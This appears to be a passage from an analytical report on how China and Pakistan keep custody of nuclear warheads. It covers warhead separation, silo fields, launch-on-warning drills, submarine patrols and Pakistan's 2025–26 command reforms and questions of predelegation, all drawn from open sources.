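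Against a deliberate order, separation provides only delay, although foreign governments might use the time to respond if they noticed the preparations.

### What separation costs

The main disadvantage of separating warheads from missiles is that the force is easier to destroy before it is ready. Wu lists four ways for a country to be sure of retaliating even after a surprise attack on an ordinary day. It can have so many weapons that some are bound to survive, keep at least one very quiet missile submarine at sea, launch silo missiles on warning, or keep mobile missiles constantly on the move. He judged in 2013 that China could not do any of these. Its mobile missiles stayed in garrisons or underground, and left only in a crisis or for training.

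Central storage makes the problem worse. The earlier calculation with 20 missiles assumed that an attacker had to find and destroy each one independently. But if a large share of the warheads is in one place, cutting off that store could disable many missiles that the attacker never found. Deep tunnels and regional stores reduce this danger. So does uncertainty about where the warheads are at any given moment, which is one reason for China to say so little about them.

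Wu describes two ways the force might operate. In the first, China receives strategic warning, meaning signs over days or weeks that war is coming, and moves its mobile missiles from underground shelters to hidden positions before an attack. In the second, the missiles stay underground during the attack, and the surviving crews then roll their launchers out and fire. The first works only if the warheads reach the missiles in time. The second allows more time, but the shelters, the warhead stores and the routes between them would all have to remain usable after the attack.

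Dispersed launchers are hard to find. In the 1991 Gulf War, the United States and its allies carried out 1,460 strikes against Iraq's Scud missiles, and Wu notes there was no evidence that they destroyed a single mobile launcher. But Chinese launch units with half a dozen trucks would be easier to spot than a single vehicle. Older mobile missiles could also fire only from sites that engineers had surveyed in advance. Cunningham writes that at least two newer types, the DF-31AG and the nuclear version of the DF-26, probably do not have this limitation.

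Moving warheads early protects them, but it could alarm an adversary into striking before China has finished, a danger Arceneaux associates with conditional control. Chinese leaders who foresaw this might delay the order too long.

Other countries might not see China moving warheads to its missiles, because the Rocket Force trains in concealment and camouflage. A single convoy would also prove little, since warheads presumably travel for maintenance too. After an AI-related strike on China, a sudden rise in warhead movements would be a useful sign that its leaders were considering more than a conventional response. Seeing no rise would be weaker evidence that they were not, because some warheads might already be at regional stores or on missiles.

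Strict control also makes China vulnerable to decapitation. If an attack killed the people who can order a higher alert level, Base 67 would have no valid order to release the warheads. China has tried to protect its command system instead of delegating authority. Its missile bases have hardened underground command centres that can send signals through hundreds of metres of rock, and it has mobile command posts in aircraft and trucks. The Rocket Force also has reserve and rear command posts, but Cunningham writes that it staffs these only at the higher alert levels. They would therefore be more useful if an attack followed a long crisis than if it came as a surprise.

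Submarines make this choice harder. A submarine on patrol can't wait for a warhead to arrive from Shaanxi, and if the radio fails, no officer can deliver an order in person. Cunningham thinks this could lead Chinese leaders to consider predelegation for the first time.

### Nuclear and conventional missiles in the same force

The Rocket Force also operates many conventional missiles, which complicates the arrangements described so far. It began doing so because China's air force and navy were weak. When new short-range missiles became available, the CMC gave them to the missile force rather than the regular army because, according to Lewis and Xue, the missile force already had the managers, logistics and experience to bring them into service quickly and cheaply. The first DF-15s arrived at the base opposite Taiwan in April 1992, and the CMC formally established the first conventional missile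 brigade a year later.

China's nuclear and conventional missile brigades have almost opposite instructions. Nuclear brigades are supposed to fire only after an enemy has attacked, and only at a few strategic targets. Conventional brigades are supposed to strike first, to seize the initiative. Both need the CMC's permission, but regional commanders can direct conventional brigades as part of a wider campaign. The same base headquarters may therefore command some units that are waiting to retaliate and others that are preparing to strike first.

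Lewis and Xue worry that a conventional war could turn nuclear without either side planning it. If China launched conventional missiles from a base that also had nuclear ones, the enemy could not immediately tell which kind they were. It might retaliate against the whole base and its command system, destroying nuclear missiles in the process. China's surviving nuclear units might then fire because they feared they were about to be lost.

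Separation makes the last step less likely, at least early in a war. If the warheads are still in storage, an attack on a missile base destroys launchers, but nobody there has a nuclear weapon to fire in panic. An enemy that believes the warheads are in storage also has less reason to mistake China's first salvo for a nuclear one. The sequence that Lewis and Xue describe is much more plausible after China has mated its warheads to its missiles, which it might do as a precaution before starting a conventional campaign.

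Some Chinese planners see an advantage in keeping nuclear and conventional missiles at the same bases. They reason that the nuclear missiles protect the conventional ones, because an enemy would hesitate to bomb a base that has both. This could work, but only if the enemy is frightened enough to hold back and not so frightened that it strikes first. According to *Issues in Sino-US Nuclear Relations*, Chinese scholars generally focus on making their country's weapons more likely to survive, while most Western scholars worry about this kind of escalation.

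Cunningham's later account is more reassuring than that of Lewis and Xue. She thinks nuclear and conventional missile units probably shared a command and communications system until at least the Taiwan crisis of 1995–96, but that the overlap has since shrunk. The brigades have separate garrisons, and some conventional brigades are connected to the network for joint operations with the other services, while nuclear brigades take orders only through the CMC's own chain. If an attack disabled a base headquarters, the Rocket Force could still reach the nuclear brigades directly, so an attack on conventional forces would be less likely to cut off nuclear ones. She warns that this trend is hard to confirm from open sources and that China could reverse it at any time.

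Some missiles undo part of this separation because they can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. The main example is the intermediate-range DF-26. An observer who sees one leave its garrison cannot know which type it will carry, and a conventional brigade that receives nuclear warheads would look much the same from above as before. For these units, the best evidence of a nuclear role would be the movement of warheads from Base 67 or a regional store.

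## China's move towards faster launch

China still stores most of its nuclear warheads apart from their missiles, but it may no longer do so for all of them. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the Pentagon reported in 2024 that China kept some units at heightened readiness and the rest in peacetime status, with launchers, missiles and warheads kept apart. China is also building three large fields of missile silos, launching satellites that can detect an attack, and practising rapid launches. There is good evidence for the silos and satellites, but much weaker evidence that China has put warheads on any of its missiles.

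### Counting warheads on missiles

In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that China had deployed up to 34 of its roughly 620 warheads in January 2026, up from 24 a year earlier. That is between 5 and 6 per cent of its stockpile. They put Russia's share at about 41 per cent.

Kristensen and Korda inferred the figure of 34 warheads partly from three American claims. The Pentagon has indicated that a few mobile missile battalions may carry warheads during peacetime exercises. It also believes that China has put missiles in more than 100 new silos, and Kristensen and Korda think some of these might receive warheads in similar exercises. US officials also told them privately in 2025 that a submarine on patrol may carry nuclear warheads. A Chinese missile submarine has 12 launch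 tubes, and they count one warhead per missile, so one submarine would account for 12 of the 34.

Kristensen and Korda say there is "considerable uncertainty" in the estimate. The Bulletin's survey gives the same number, but both men helped write it, so it is not independent confirmation.

### Three fields of silos

Since March 2020 China has been building 320 silos for solid-fuel intercontinental missiles in its northern deserts: 120 at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 at Yulin. They stand about three kilometres apart, presumably so that an attacker would need at least one warhead for each. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the fields are also beyond the reach of American conventional cruise missiles. China is building another 30 silos elsewhere for its older liquid-fuel missiles.

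The U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) states that China has "likely loaded" more than 100 of the new silos with DF-31-class missiles. A year earlier, the department had mentioned only "at least some" missiles, as Korda (2026) points out in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*.

Korda's team at the Federation of American Scientists monitors the fields with commercial satellite images, and as of January 2026 had not found enough evidence to corroborate the Pentagon's claim. By July it had still seen no widespread loading in images from several companies. This doesn't refute the claim, since crews could have loaded missiles when no commercial satellite was overhead. Korda suggests the Pentagon may have relied on informants or intercepted communications, which outsiders cannot check.

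Some silos may not have worked until recently. In early 2024 American intelligence reported that corruption had left China with silo lids that kept missiles from launching properly. That spring, covers appeared over more than 30 silos at Yumen. They were too low for crews to load missiles underneath, so the Bulletin's analysts think the covers hid repairs.

China could also keep missiles in the silos without warheads and add the warheads only in a crisis, perhaps partly as a signal to the adversary. It would then need to store the warheads nearby. Hami has two underground complexes, which China completed in 2022 and 2023, and workers have been tunnelling next to the probable headquarters at Yumen since early 2025. These could be warhead stores, but nobody has confirmed this. The analysts have found no such complex at Yulin.

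The Bulletin's analysts can match the Pentagon's estimate that China has more than 600 warheads only by assigning up to 160 of them to missiles in the new silos. If the Pentagon is right, China has probably made warheads for these missiles, but it may still be storing them.

Schneider (2026), a former Pentagon official, argues in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* that the Pentagon still underestimates China. He thinks its figure of "more than 100" loaded silos really means about 150. He also rejects its finding that warhead production has slowed, arguing that China could not arm so many new missiles at a slower rate. This objection is reasonable, but even if China has made more warheads than the Pentagon thinks, we could not infer from this where it keeps them.

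### Practising an early warning counterstrike

The Pentagon believes the loaded silos are "very likely" meant for an early warning counterstrike (launch on warning). Silo missiles suit this purpose because they can launch quickly and sit in fixed locations that an enemy can target.

China would also need to detect an attack early. It probably had five warning satellites by early 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, they can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of its launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. Large ground radars can then track the incoming missile from thousands of kilometres away.

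In December 2024 China fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre. The Pentagon had noted a similar test in September 2023, according to the Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*. *CMPR 2024 Thoughts* (2024), a post on an analyst's blog, interprets a practice launch described in the Pentagon's 2024 report as a launch-on-warning drill, because the Pentagon described it under that heading. The blogger suspects the missiles came from training silos at Jilantai, but accepts that outsiders cannot know what the launch was meant to test.

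Mobile units have practised something similar. In a 2021 exercise, a battalion learned that an enemy missile would "kill" it in five minutes, and its commander ordered an immediate launch instead of the usual evacuation. Chinese reports did not specify whether the battalion had nuclear or conventional missiles. The Pentagon also describes "high alert duty" drills, in which a brigade keeps one battalion ready to launch rapidly. That battalion might have warheads on its missiles, or the Central Military Commission (CMC) might keep the warheads in a store nearby.

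Analysts disagree about what these changes mean. *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026), a paper from a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, concludes that China is probably adopting an early warning counterstrike posture but still keeps to its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Launching on a correct warning would keep that promise because the enemy would already have fired, but launching on a false warning would break it unintentionally.

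The Bulletin's analysts are more cautious. They think China may only want to be able to disperse its forces and launch quickly in a crisis, without firing on warning of an attack. They note that China has kept missiles in silos for decades, and would presumably have tried to launch those before an attack destroyed them.

China's official statements do not make clear whether it would launch before incoming warheads land. In April 2026 the government told a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that its forces keep "a moderate level of alert" in normal times and would strike back if the country "suffers a nuclear attack". Read strictly, this means that warheads have to land first, but the wording could also cover missiles already in flight.

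In the most recent assessment, *China's Nuclear Buildup*, published on 1 December, Zhang (2026) is more sceptical and sees "real limits" in the force's readiness and in its submarines. Zhang uses Chinese-language sources to argue that China is expanding its arsenal mainly because it fears that American weapons and missile defences could prevent it from retaliating. The Pentagon published its last two annual reports in the second half of December, so a new estimate of how many silos are loaded may appear soon.

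### Warheads at sea

China has six Type 094 missile submarines, based mainly on Hainan Island. The Pentagon reported that they began "near-continuous" patrols in 2021. Satellite images suggest at least one boat is at sea some of the time. On 8 March 2026, however, four were in port on Hainan and the other two at a shipyard, so China had no missile submarine on patrol that day.

US officials have told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that Chinese submarines carry nuclear warheads on patrol, but they have not confirmed this publicly. In July 2025 Chinese state television showed a sailor on patrol promising that his unit would fire "without hesitation" if ordered. This suggests that the submarine was ready for war, but the broadcaster had an obvious interest in giving that impression. In July 2026 China test-fired a submarine missile more than 7,200 kilometres into the Pacific. This is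 also weak evidence of warheads on patrol, because a test missile does not need a nuclear warhead.

The best argument that the warheads are on board is that a submarine without them would have to return to port in a crisis to collect them, and would be easy to attack there. But the CMC has traditionally been reluctant to hand warheads to the armed services, and giving them to the navy in peacetime would be a major change. If China does keep any warheads on missiles for weeks at a time, they are most likely on submarines.

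### How the purges affect custody

In July 2023 President Xi replaced the Rocket Force's commander and its political commissar, who is responsible for party control, with officers from the navy and air force. The U.S. Department of Defense reports that the purge also included deputy commanders and a leading engineer. By its count, eight of the 42 military officers who joined the Communist Party's Central Committee in 2022 have since lost their posts or come under investigation.

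Investigators have also targeted members of the CMC. Vice Chairman He Weidong was reportedly detained in March 2025. Admiral Miao Hua, whose job included ensuring the military's political loyalty, had been suspended a few months earlier.

The Bulletin's analysts infer that Xi may be less willing to let the military put warheads on missiles in peacetime. This is plausible but uncertain, because much of what is publicly known about the investigations concerns corruption in buying weapons and promoting officers. An officer who took bribes might still obey orders about nuclear weapons. Xi also chose the new commanders partly for their loyalty, so he may trust them more than their predecessors.

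Keeping warheads in storage would not solve the problem of trust either, because Base 67, which stores them, is also part of the Rocket Force. Storage would make Xi safer only if he trusted Base 67's officers more than those in the missile brigades, or thought the two groups unlikely to conspire.

The purges may even have made the silos more usable, because the corruption investigation probably led the Rocket Force to repair the faulty lids. Kristensen and Korda raised their estimate of deployed warheads from 24 to 34 during the purges, so they evidently don't think distrust has stopped deployment altogether.

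### Replacing the lost brakes

Once a warhead is on a silo missile, nobody has to release it from storage, transport it, inspect it or attach it before a launch. A 2026 study by Matthew Bruzzese, which the Bulletin cites, suggests that brigade personnel at the silo fields probably attach the warheads themselves. Other brigades probably rely on their base for this work. The unit that fires a silo missile may therefore also handle its warhead, even if the warheads are in storage when a crisis begins.

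The Soviet Union faced the same problem in the 1960s and built a command network that could block launches. China would need locks that a crew could not easily bypass, someone outside the crew to hold the unlocking codes, and communications that could deliver an order and the codes within minutes. Outsiders do not know whether China has such locks. Without them, the main safeguards against an unauthorised launch would be the crew's discipline and a two-person rule.

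Silos are easier to control than submarines, because buried cables can connect them to headquarters and guards can reach them quickly. A submarine has to receive its orders by radio. If it also needed to receive the codes that way, an enemy could leave it unable to retaliate by destroying the transmitters, but keeping the codes on board might let the crew fire without the leaders' permission. China's submarines are noisy and would probably stay in protected waters in the South China Sea or the Bohai Sea during a war, which should make them easier to contact. Predelegation would let crews retaliate after losing contact, but there is no public evidence that China has adopted it.

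Putting warheads on missiles also removes the delay that protects China against false warnings. The United States tries to reduce the risk of acting on a false warning by requiring two different kinds of sensor to confirm an attack, a practice called "dual phenomenology". Korda thinks China may intend its satellites and radars to work the same way.

The Jamestown Foundation's analysts doubt that China has such a rule. Their main evidence is that Chinese researchers want to combine data from many sensors into a single assessment, often with machine learning. Combining the data is faster and still works if one sensor fails. But officers who see only the combined assessment may not realise when it rests mainly on one faulty source. A 2018 review of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI also found more concern about missing a real attack than about false alarms.

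Korda's evidence shows that China could check one sensor against another, but not that China requires this check before a launch. Jamestown's evidence comes largely from published research, which may differ from secret operating procedures. Its analysts do not claim high confidence, but they think China is unlikely to automate retaliation. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

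### How much time each posture allows

The table below compares the main possibilities. The Pentagon has not published a launch time for Chinese silo missiles, so the table uses the seven minutes that Blair's estimates leave Russia to send an order and launch.

| Where the warhead is | What has to happen | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Central store in Shaanxi | Release, transport, inspection, mating and a launch order | More than 20 hours for the base in Liaoning, less for nearer bases |
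| Store at a silo field | Release, a short journey, mating and a launch order | Probably hours for the first missiles |
| On a silo missile | A launch order | About seven minutes |
| On a submarine at sea | A launch order by radio | Minutes if the boat is in contact, longer if it is not |

A local store of warheads shortens the journey, but arming a whole field would still take time. If ten teams worked at Yumen and each needed four hours per missile (both invented figures), they would take 48 hours to arm all 120 silos. With a delay like that, China might have to begin well before it expected an attack.

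With warheads already on the missiles, China's leaders would have far less time to think. If the alert reached them four minutes after an enemy launch, they would have 19 minutes to decide for a missile that takes 30 minutes to arrive, and four minutes for a submarine-launched missile that takes 15.

China could not complete its six-stage alert procedure in either period if it started only when the warning arrived. Leaders could complete most of the stages earlier in a crisis, leaving only the final order. The CMC would keep control, but bases would be ready to fire before anyone knew whether an attack was coming. Leaders could also authorise fewer people to make the decision, which would save time but reduce the chance that someone would object.

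China could keep most of its warheads in storage on ordinary days and prepare to launch on warning only in a crisis. The Bulletin's analysts expect that a nuclear attack would probably follow a period of tension or conventional war, which would give China time to mount the warheads on missiles. Under this arrangement, false alarms would be dangerous mainly during crises.

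## Pakistan's military custody and its codes

Pakistan, like China, keeps its warheads apart from their missiles in peacetime. But it wants its weapons to deter an invasion by India's larger conventional forces, so it might have to move some of them to a battlefield soon after a war started. The army has custody of the weapons, and constitutional changes in November 2025 strengthened the army chief's legal control over them. Outsiders know much more about the offices and committees that control the weapons than about the locks on them.

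### Who decides and who has custody

Legal authority over nuclear use belongs to the National Command Authority (NCA), a group of ministers and military commanders under the prime minister. Khan (2019) describes its two committees in *Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)*. The Employment Control Committee approves response options and controls the deployment and use of strategic forces in a crisis or war. The Development Control Committee oversees the building of the arsenal. Khan is the retired brigadier who told Arceneaux why Pakistan had refused American permissive action links (PALs).

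An army lieutenant general heads the NCA's secretariat, the Strategic Plans Division (SPD), which has more than 100 officers from all three services. The SPD plans nuclear operations, stores and guards the warheads, and controls every movement of nuclear forces. The army, navy and air force each have a strategic force command, which trains the crews and maintains the missiles and aircraft. In peacetime, therefore, the people who would fire the weapons do not have the warheads. The same is true in China, and in Russia for non-strategic weapons.

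The army designed this system and showed it to the civilians afterwards. *Thinking about Pakistan's Nuclear Security in Peacetime, Crisis and War* (Clary, 2010) traces it to a small research cell under Major General Khalid Kidwai. The army chief asked Kidwai for proposals after Pakistan's nuclear tests in May 1998, and the next army chief, General Pervez Musharraf, approved the scheme that December. Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif was briefed on it in April 1999, and Musharraf overthrew him that October. The government formally created the NCA in February 2000, with Kidwai as the first head of the SPD.

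Military control is older than these bodies. Khan dates it to 1977, when the army removed Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, who had started the weapons programme. In July 1993 President Ghulam Ishaq Khan, a civilian, handed all nuclear matters to the army chief before resigning. Pakistan elected a new government a few months later, but the army chief kept control of nuclear policy.

Civilians regained the chair of the NCA in stages. Under an ordinance of December 2007, the president, then Musharraf, was chairman and the prime minister was vice-chairman, as Dawn reported in *President to head Command Authority*. After Musharraf resigned, his successor handed the chair to the prime minister, and parliament put this arrangement into the National Command Authority Act of 2010.

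The Act also lets the chairman of the NCA delegate some or all of its powers to senior officers. According to Khan, the Act made the SPD and the joint military headquarters above it the legal as well as the actual authority on nuclear matters, acting on the prime minister's behalf. He finds it hard to believe that Sharif, who returned as prime minister in 2013, had complete command of sensitive nuclear questions. Sharif's party had promised to review the NCA system but then left it alone.

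A Pakistani prime minister therefore has more authority on paper than in practice. A prime minister who ordered a nuclear strike would need the SPD to release the warheads, much as a Russian president needs the General Staff. It is less clear whether the generals could act without the prime minister. Under Pakistani law, they cannot start a nuclear war on their own unless the chairman has delegated that power, but they control the warheads, the launchers and probably the codes.

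### What the 2025 amendment changed

Until 2025 the SPD worked under the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Committee, who was also responsible for operational control of the strategic forces. The chairman outranked most other officers but commanded no field army. Dominican Republic Post's *Why Pakistan overhauled its military command structure after five decades* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera article, describes the chairman as a coordinator with no authority over the navy or air force.

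The 27th Amendment, which took effect on 13 November 2025, abolished the chairman's office from 27 November. Article 243 of *The Constitution of Pakistan* now makes the army chief "concurrently the Chief of the Defense Forces". It also creates the post of Commander of the National Strategic Command, whose holder must come from the army. The prime minister appoints the commander on the army chief's recommendation.

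Field Marshal Asim Munir, the army chief, became the first Chief of Defence Forces on 4 December 2025. On 24 July 2026 Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif promoted Lieutenant General Aamer Raza to full general and made him the first commander, according to The Express Tribune's *PM promotes Gen Aamer Raza to four-star rank, appoints him Commander National* (2026). The post had been in the constitution for about eight months by then, but nobody had held it.

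The detailed laws contain little about what the commander does. The *Pakistan Army (Amendment) Act, 2025* (National Assembly of Pakistan, 2025) sets a renewable three-year term and bars the courts from questioning the appointment, but does not define the commander's duties. Two retired Indian generals write in The Quint (2026), an Indian news site, that the new command unites the three services' strategic forces under one headquarters. The European Union's asylum agency, EUAA, reports that the commander oversees nuclear command and answers through the army's chain of command.

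On 20 August 2026 both houses of parliament passed two further bills, which were not on the National Assembly's original agenda and went through it within hours. The National Assembly of Pakistan's *National Command Authority (Amendment) Act, 2026* (2026) replaces the abolished chairman with the army chief throughout the 2010 Act and gives the commander a seat on the NCA. The prime minister still chairs the NCA.

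The balance of seats hardly changed. The NCA's members were previously the prime minister, four ministers, four military chiefs and the head of the SPD. The amendment removes one seat, apparently the army chief's old one, since he now takes the seat of the chairman, whose post was abolished. The commander takes the vacant seat. The last chairman was also an army general, so the army has gained no extra vote. But the law reserves the commander's seat for an army officer whom the army chief has recommended, whereas the joint chiefs' committee was meant to represent all three services. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, described the committee's abolition as the end of nearly five decades of joint-service representation.

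Replacing the chairman's title may matter more in the clause on delegation. Khan's summary of the 2010 Act lists the chairman of the joint chiefs among the officers to whom the prime minister can delegate the NCA's powers. If the clause does read that way, the prime minister can now delegate them to the army chief. That would give the army chief a lawful basis for ordering a launch himself, although delegating a committee's powers is not the same as giving a missile battery permission to fire.

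The second bill also leaves room for dispute. The National Assembly of Pakistan's *Defense Forces of Pakistan Act, 2026* (2026) gives the Chief of Defence Forces "operational command and control of the Armed Forces" and overrides any conflicting law. It neither mentions nuclear weapons nor exempts the NCA's powers, so a general could argue that operational command covers the missile units too. The better reading is probably that the NCA still decides on nuclear use, because parliament amended the NCA's own law on the same day rather than repealing it. Officials quoted by The Quint said the same before the vote, and Nukta, a Pakistani news site, reported that the changes kept the oversight structures under the prime minister.

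Chatham House's *Pakistan's 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025) concludes that Munir will have full command of the SPD. This is plausible, since the SPD worked under the chairman he replaces. If so, the chain that guards the warheads and the chain that runs the launchers both lead to an officer who also commands the field army, whereas they used to lead to a chairman with no troops of his own. Separate custody is therefore a weaker safeguard against a decision made at the top, as in China.

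The prime minister would also struggle to dismiss Munir. Under the constitution, a field marshal can be removed only through the procedure for impeaching a president, which requires a two-thirds majority in parliament. This protection comes with the rank, so a future army chief who was only a general would not have it. Munir himself can retire most officers, but not those appointed under Article 243, which by its wording includes the commander.

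The case for the reform, published in South Asian Voices, is that a single chain of command reduces the risk that bureaucratic divisions will cause inadvertent escalation. Such a chain could well pass orders faster and with less confusion, but it also leaves fewer independent people to question them. The generals writing in The Quint fear that civilian oversight will become "strictly informational", though as retired Indian officers they are not neutral. They also point out that Raza has never served in the SPD or the army's strategic force command, so he may depend heavily on the division's staff at first.

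### The brakes that officials describe

Pakistan's storage of warheads apart from launchers is the best-supported of its checks on nuclear use. Musharraf said in January 2003 that missiles and warheads were "not permitted together" and were geographically separated. Clary found support for this in several official and unofficial sources outside Pakistan, and described a consensus among public sources.

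Pakistan may also keep the warheads in pieces, but this is less certain. In 2001 the US Department of Defense judged that they were "probably stored in component form" and that Pakistan could probably assemble them fairly quickly. Ashley Tellis, an American specialist who often advised his government, told Congress in 2008 that Pakistan generally assembled them as a crisis was beginning. If the nuclear core and its trigger are stored in different places, a thief would have to rob both, and a fire in one could not set off a complete weapon. Khan wrote in 2019 that essential components were separated in peacetime, but most of the foreign evidence is from before 2010 and so predates the short-range missiles that give Pakistan its strongest reason to keep weapons ready.

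The number of stores is also uncertain. Clary thought the evidence plausibly pointed to between a handful and a few dozen, and one news agency, without naming its sources, reported as many as six, mostly south of the capital. A small number is easier to guard against terrorists and disloyal insiders, but India would also need to attack fewer places. Clary considered the danger from terrorists and insiders more pronounced in Pakistan than in any other established nuclear-armed state.

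Almost all the evidence for the remaining controls comes from Pakistanis. Pakistani officials say they screen and monitor people who work with nuclear weapons, but outsiders cannot check how many fail or what happens to them. American officials have offered some general reassurance. Admiral Michael Mullen, then the most senior American military officer, said in 2009 that the United States had invested "fairly significantly" over three years in helping Pakistan improve nuclear security, and that he was satisfied with the progress. He did not describe particular procedures, and he had a diplomatic reason to sound confident.

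Khan writes that the SPD has "most likely" developed a system of codes and a rule that two or three people must take part in using a weapon, and that Pakistani warheads "likely" have codes built in when technicians assemble them. A weapon would work only after the NCA had authorised its use, the SPD had released the code and someone had entered it. Such a system would be a locally made equivalent of a PAL, which would fit with Pakistan's refusal of American PALs.

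Khan's wording is cautious for a former insider. He may be protecting secrets, or he may not know how the present system works. He also doubts that Pakistan has control technology comparable to what the superpowers used in the Cold War, and says the sophistication of its command system is unknown. It would be unsafe to assume that a Pakistani lock could withstand a skilled crew with several days to work on it, an assumption the CIA did not make even about the Soviet devices.

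How well the locks protect the weapons would depend on several practical details. A code that blocks the firing circuit deep inside a warhead is hard to bypass, but a switch on the outside might not be. A single code for many weapons would be quicker to send, but one leak would compromise them all. The most important detail is when the code leaves the SPD, which nobody outside Pakistan knows. If the code travels with the warhead in a sealed envelope, the lock protects against theft from a store but hardly against the unit that has the envelope. Keeping the code at headquarters until the order to fire would protect against that unit as well, but the unit could then fire only if the radio still worked.

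In 2012 Pakistan's military announced that the NCA had a "fully automated" command and control support system, after using it in a test of an air-launched cruise missile. It said the system shows decision-makers where their strategic forces are and tracks a missile in flight. Despite the phrase "fully automated", the military did not say that a computer could order a launch, as it could have in the automatic version of Perimeter that Soviet designers rejected.

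### Why a war would strain these brakes

According to Khan, Pakistan at first relied on what he calls a recessed deterrent, in which weapons meant to threaten Indian cities stayed in storage. Because India needed time to mobilise its army, Pakistan expected to see the preparations and either raise its own readiness or find a diplomatic way out before the fighting started.

India then began planning for faster attacks. In January 2000 its defence minister and army chief spoke of fighting a limited conventional war without provoking a nuclear response. After a ten-month military standoff in 2001 and 2002, Indian planners developed this idea into the plan commonly known as Cold Start, a quick attack across the border with little or no notice, probably in response to a terrorist attack. Pakistan is long and narrow, so even a shallow advance could threaten important territory. A warhead that takes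 days to assemble and deliver would be of little use against such an attack.

Pakistan responded in 2011 by introducing Nasr, a ballistic missile with a maximum range of 60 to 70 kilometres. It wanted to make India doubt that it could win a limited war without heavy losses. A launcher with this range has to be close to the troops it supports, which puts it at risk from Indian artillery, aircraft and tanks. Pakistan objects to the term "tactical nuclear weapon" and calls Nasr a short-range strategic system, which fits its claim that the NCA controls Nasr like any other nuclear weapon.

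Nuclear units take their orders through a dedicated network run by the SPD, while the three services use separate networks for conventional operations. Khan writes that conventional field commanders have no part in nuclear decisions. A general losing a tank battle would therefore have no authority to order the Nasr battery next to him to fire. This separation is a real safeguard against unauthorised use. But the battery would depend on the same general for protection, and the two networks would need to share enough information to keep his troops away from the target area.

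India might also try to destroy the weapons before Pakistan used them. Clary reports that Pakistani planners start with the number of explosions they think would cause India unacceptable damage, then add warheads to cover technical failures, losses to Indian defences and losses to Indian attacks. To use invented figures, if they wanted 20 explosions and expected half of their warheads to be lost or fail, they would need 40. The allowance for Indian attacks shows that the planners take a disarming strike seriously. Spare warheads reduce the pressure to disperse the weapons early, but they also give Pakistan more weapons to guard.

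Dispersing the weapons would make them harder for India to destroy but easier to steal, damage or misuse. The American political scientist Scott Sagan calls this the "vulnerability-invulnerability paradox". Coded locks would make dispersal less dangerous, but Pakistan would still have to send the codes to wherever the weapons were.

India and Pakistan are so close that neither is likely to get enough warning to launch before incoming missiles land, so Khan expects both to launch only on an explicit order from the leadership. But short distances also help Pakistan keep central control during a war, as long as someone at the centre is alive to give the order. Its nuclear units are on its own territory and not far from headquarters, so officers could use several backup channels, or even drive to a battery with a message.

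Submarines would not have this advantage. Pakistan announced in 2017 that it had fired a cruise missile from an underwater platform, but by 2019 it had not decided whether nuclear-armed submarines would patrol continuously or stay in harbour. Khan expects predelegation to be an especially difficult question for submarines.

### Does control pass down early?

Arceneaux and Feaver class Pakistani control as conditional, meaning that lower units are given the ability to fire once a crisis is in its early stages. In Arceneaux's account, such choices depend on whether a state has a stronger conventional enemy nearby, how severe the domestic threats to its government are, and how much autonomy its military has. Pakistan has a powerful neighbour, a history of four coups and an army that largely runs its own affairs. Fear of India is a reason to pass control down, but weapons could then be lost to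 insiders or militants, so Pakistan compromises by waiting until a crisis begins.

The political scientist Vipin Narang reaches a similar conclusion from Pakistan's strategy. He calls it "asymmetric escalation", a threat to use nuclear weapons first and early against a conventional attack. For India to believe the threat, Pakistan must be able to get weapons ready at the front before the battle is over. Officers there would then have complete weapons while the leadership was still deciding whether to use them.

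Kidwai, who ran the SPD for well over a decade, has publicly denied that this means a loss of control. According to Khan, he said at Stanford University in March 2015 that the SPD's procedures let the NCA keep assertive control of all weapons at all times, in peace, crisis and war. Taken literally, that assurance rules out predelegation, even for Nasr.

Kidwai knew the system better than any of his critics, but he had reasons to say this whether or not it was true. Pakistan wants the United States and other governments to trust it with nuclear weapons. Admitting that battery commanders could fire on their own would alarm those governments and might encourage plans to seize or destroy the arsenal. But a little doubt about central control might help deter India, so a convincing denial could also hurt Pakistan.

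Khan's account lies between these positions. He repeats the official view that control stays central, but argues that it could "likely tilt towards partial pre-delegation" once Pakistan has deployed its weapons. By this he means that commanders holding nuclear weapons would have standing instructions in case communications failed, and backup channels to make that less likely. He does not say whether the instructions would be to fire, wait or withdraw. He also reports that officials have spoken of contingency plans for both centralised control and "organized pre-delegation", which is hard to reconcile with Kidwai's assurance.

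He sets out three options for a crisis:

1. Pakistan could disperse complete weapons with their missiles and issue partial predelegation orders, while trying to keep control from the centre. This is the most reliable way to make sure that weapons can fire, and carries the greatest risk of an unauthorised launch.
2. It could disperse the warheads and missiles separately and join them in the field only when the NCA ordered it. This is safer, but the weapons might not be ready in time. Khan thinks it highly unlikely that Pakistan would rely on this option.
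3. It could leave everything in storage. This would be the most stable choice in a crisis, but India might conclude that it could attack without facing a nuclear response.

It is reasonable for Khan to think the first option more likely, but he infers this from the logic of Pakistan's position, not from any disclosed order. His view is also not fully independent of other scholars' work. He draws repeatedly on a thesis that Clary wrote in 2005 at the American naval school where Khan later became a research professor, including for the judgement that Pakistan would put readiness ahead of safety to avoid defeat. Arceneaux, meanwhile, interviewed Khan. Several scholars agree that Pakistan would pass control down, but some of them are relying on each other.

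Part of the disagreement comes from treating authority and physical ability as the same thing. Kidwai was talking about who may decide to use a weapon, while Arceneaux and Feaver classify control by who is able to use one. Both descriptions would be correct if the NCA kept every decision for itself while Nasr crews had complete weapons in their hands. The remaining conflict is over the code. If crews cannot fire until the SPD sends it, Pakistan has kept a strong physical check on the weapons' use in the field. If crews receive the code in advance, or can fire without it, only orders and discipline prevent them from firing.

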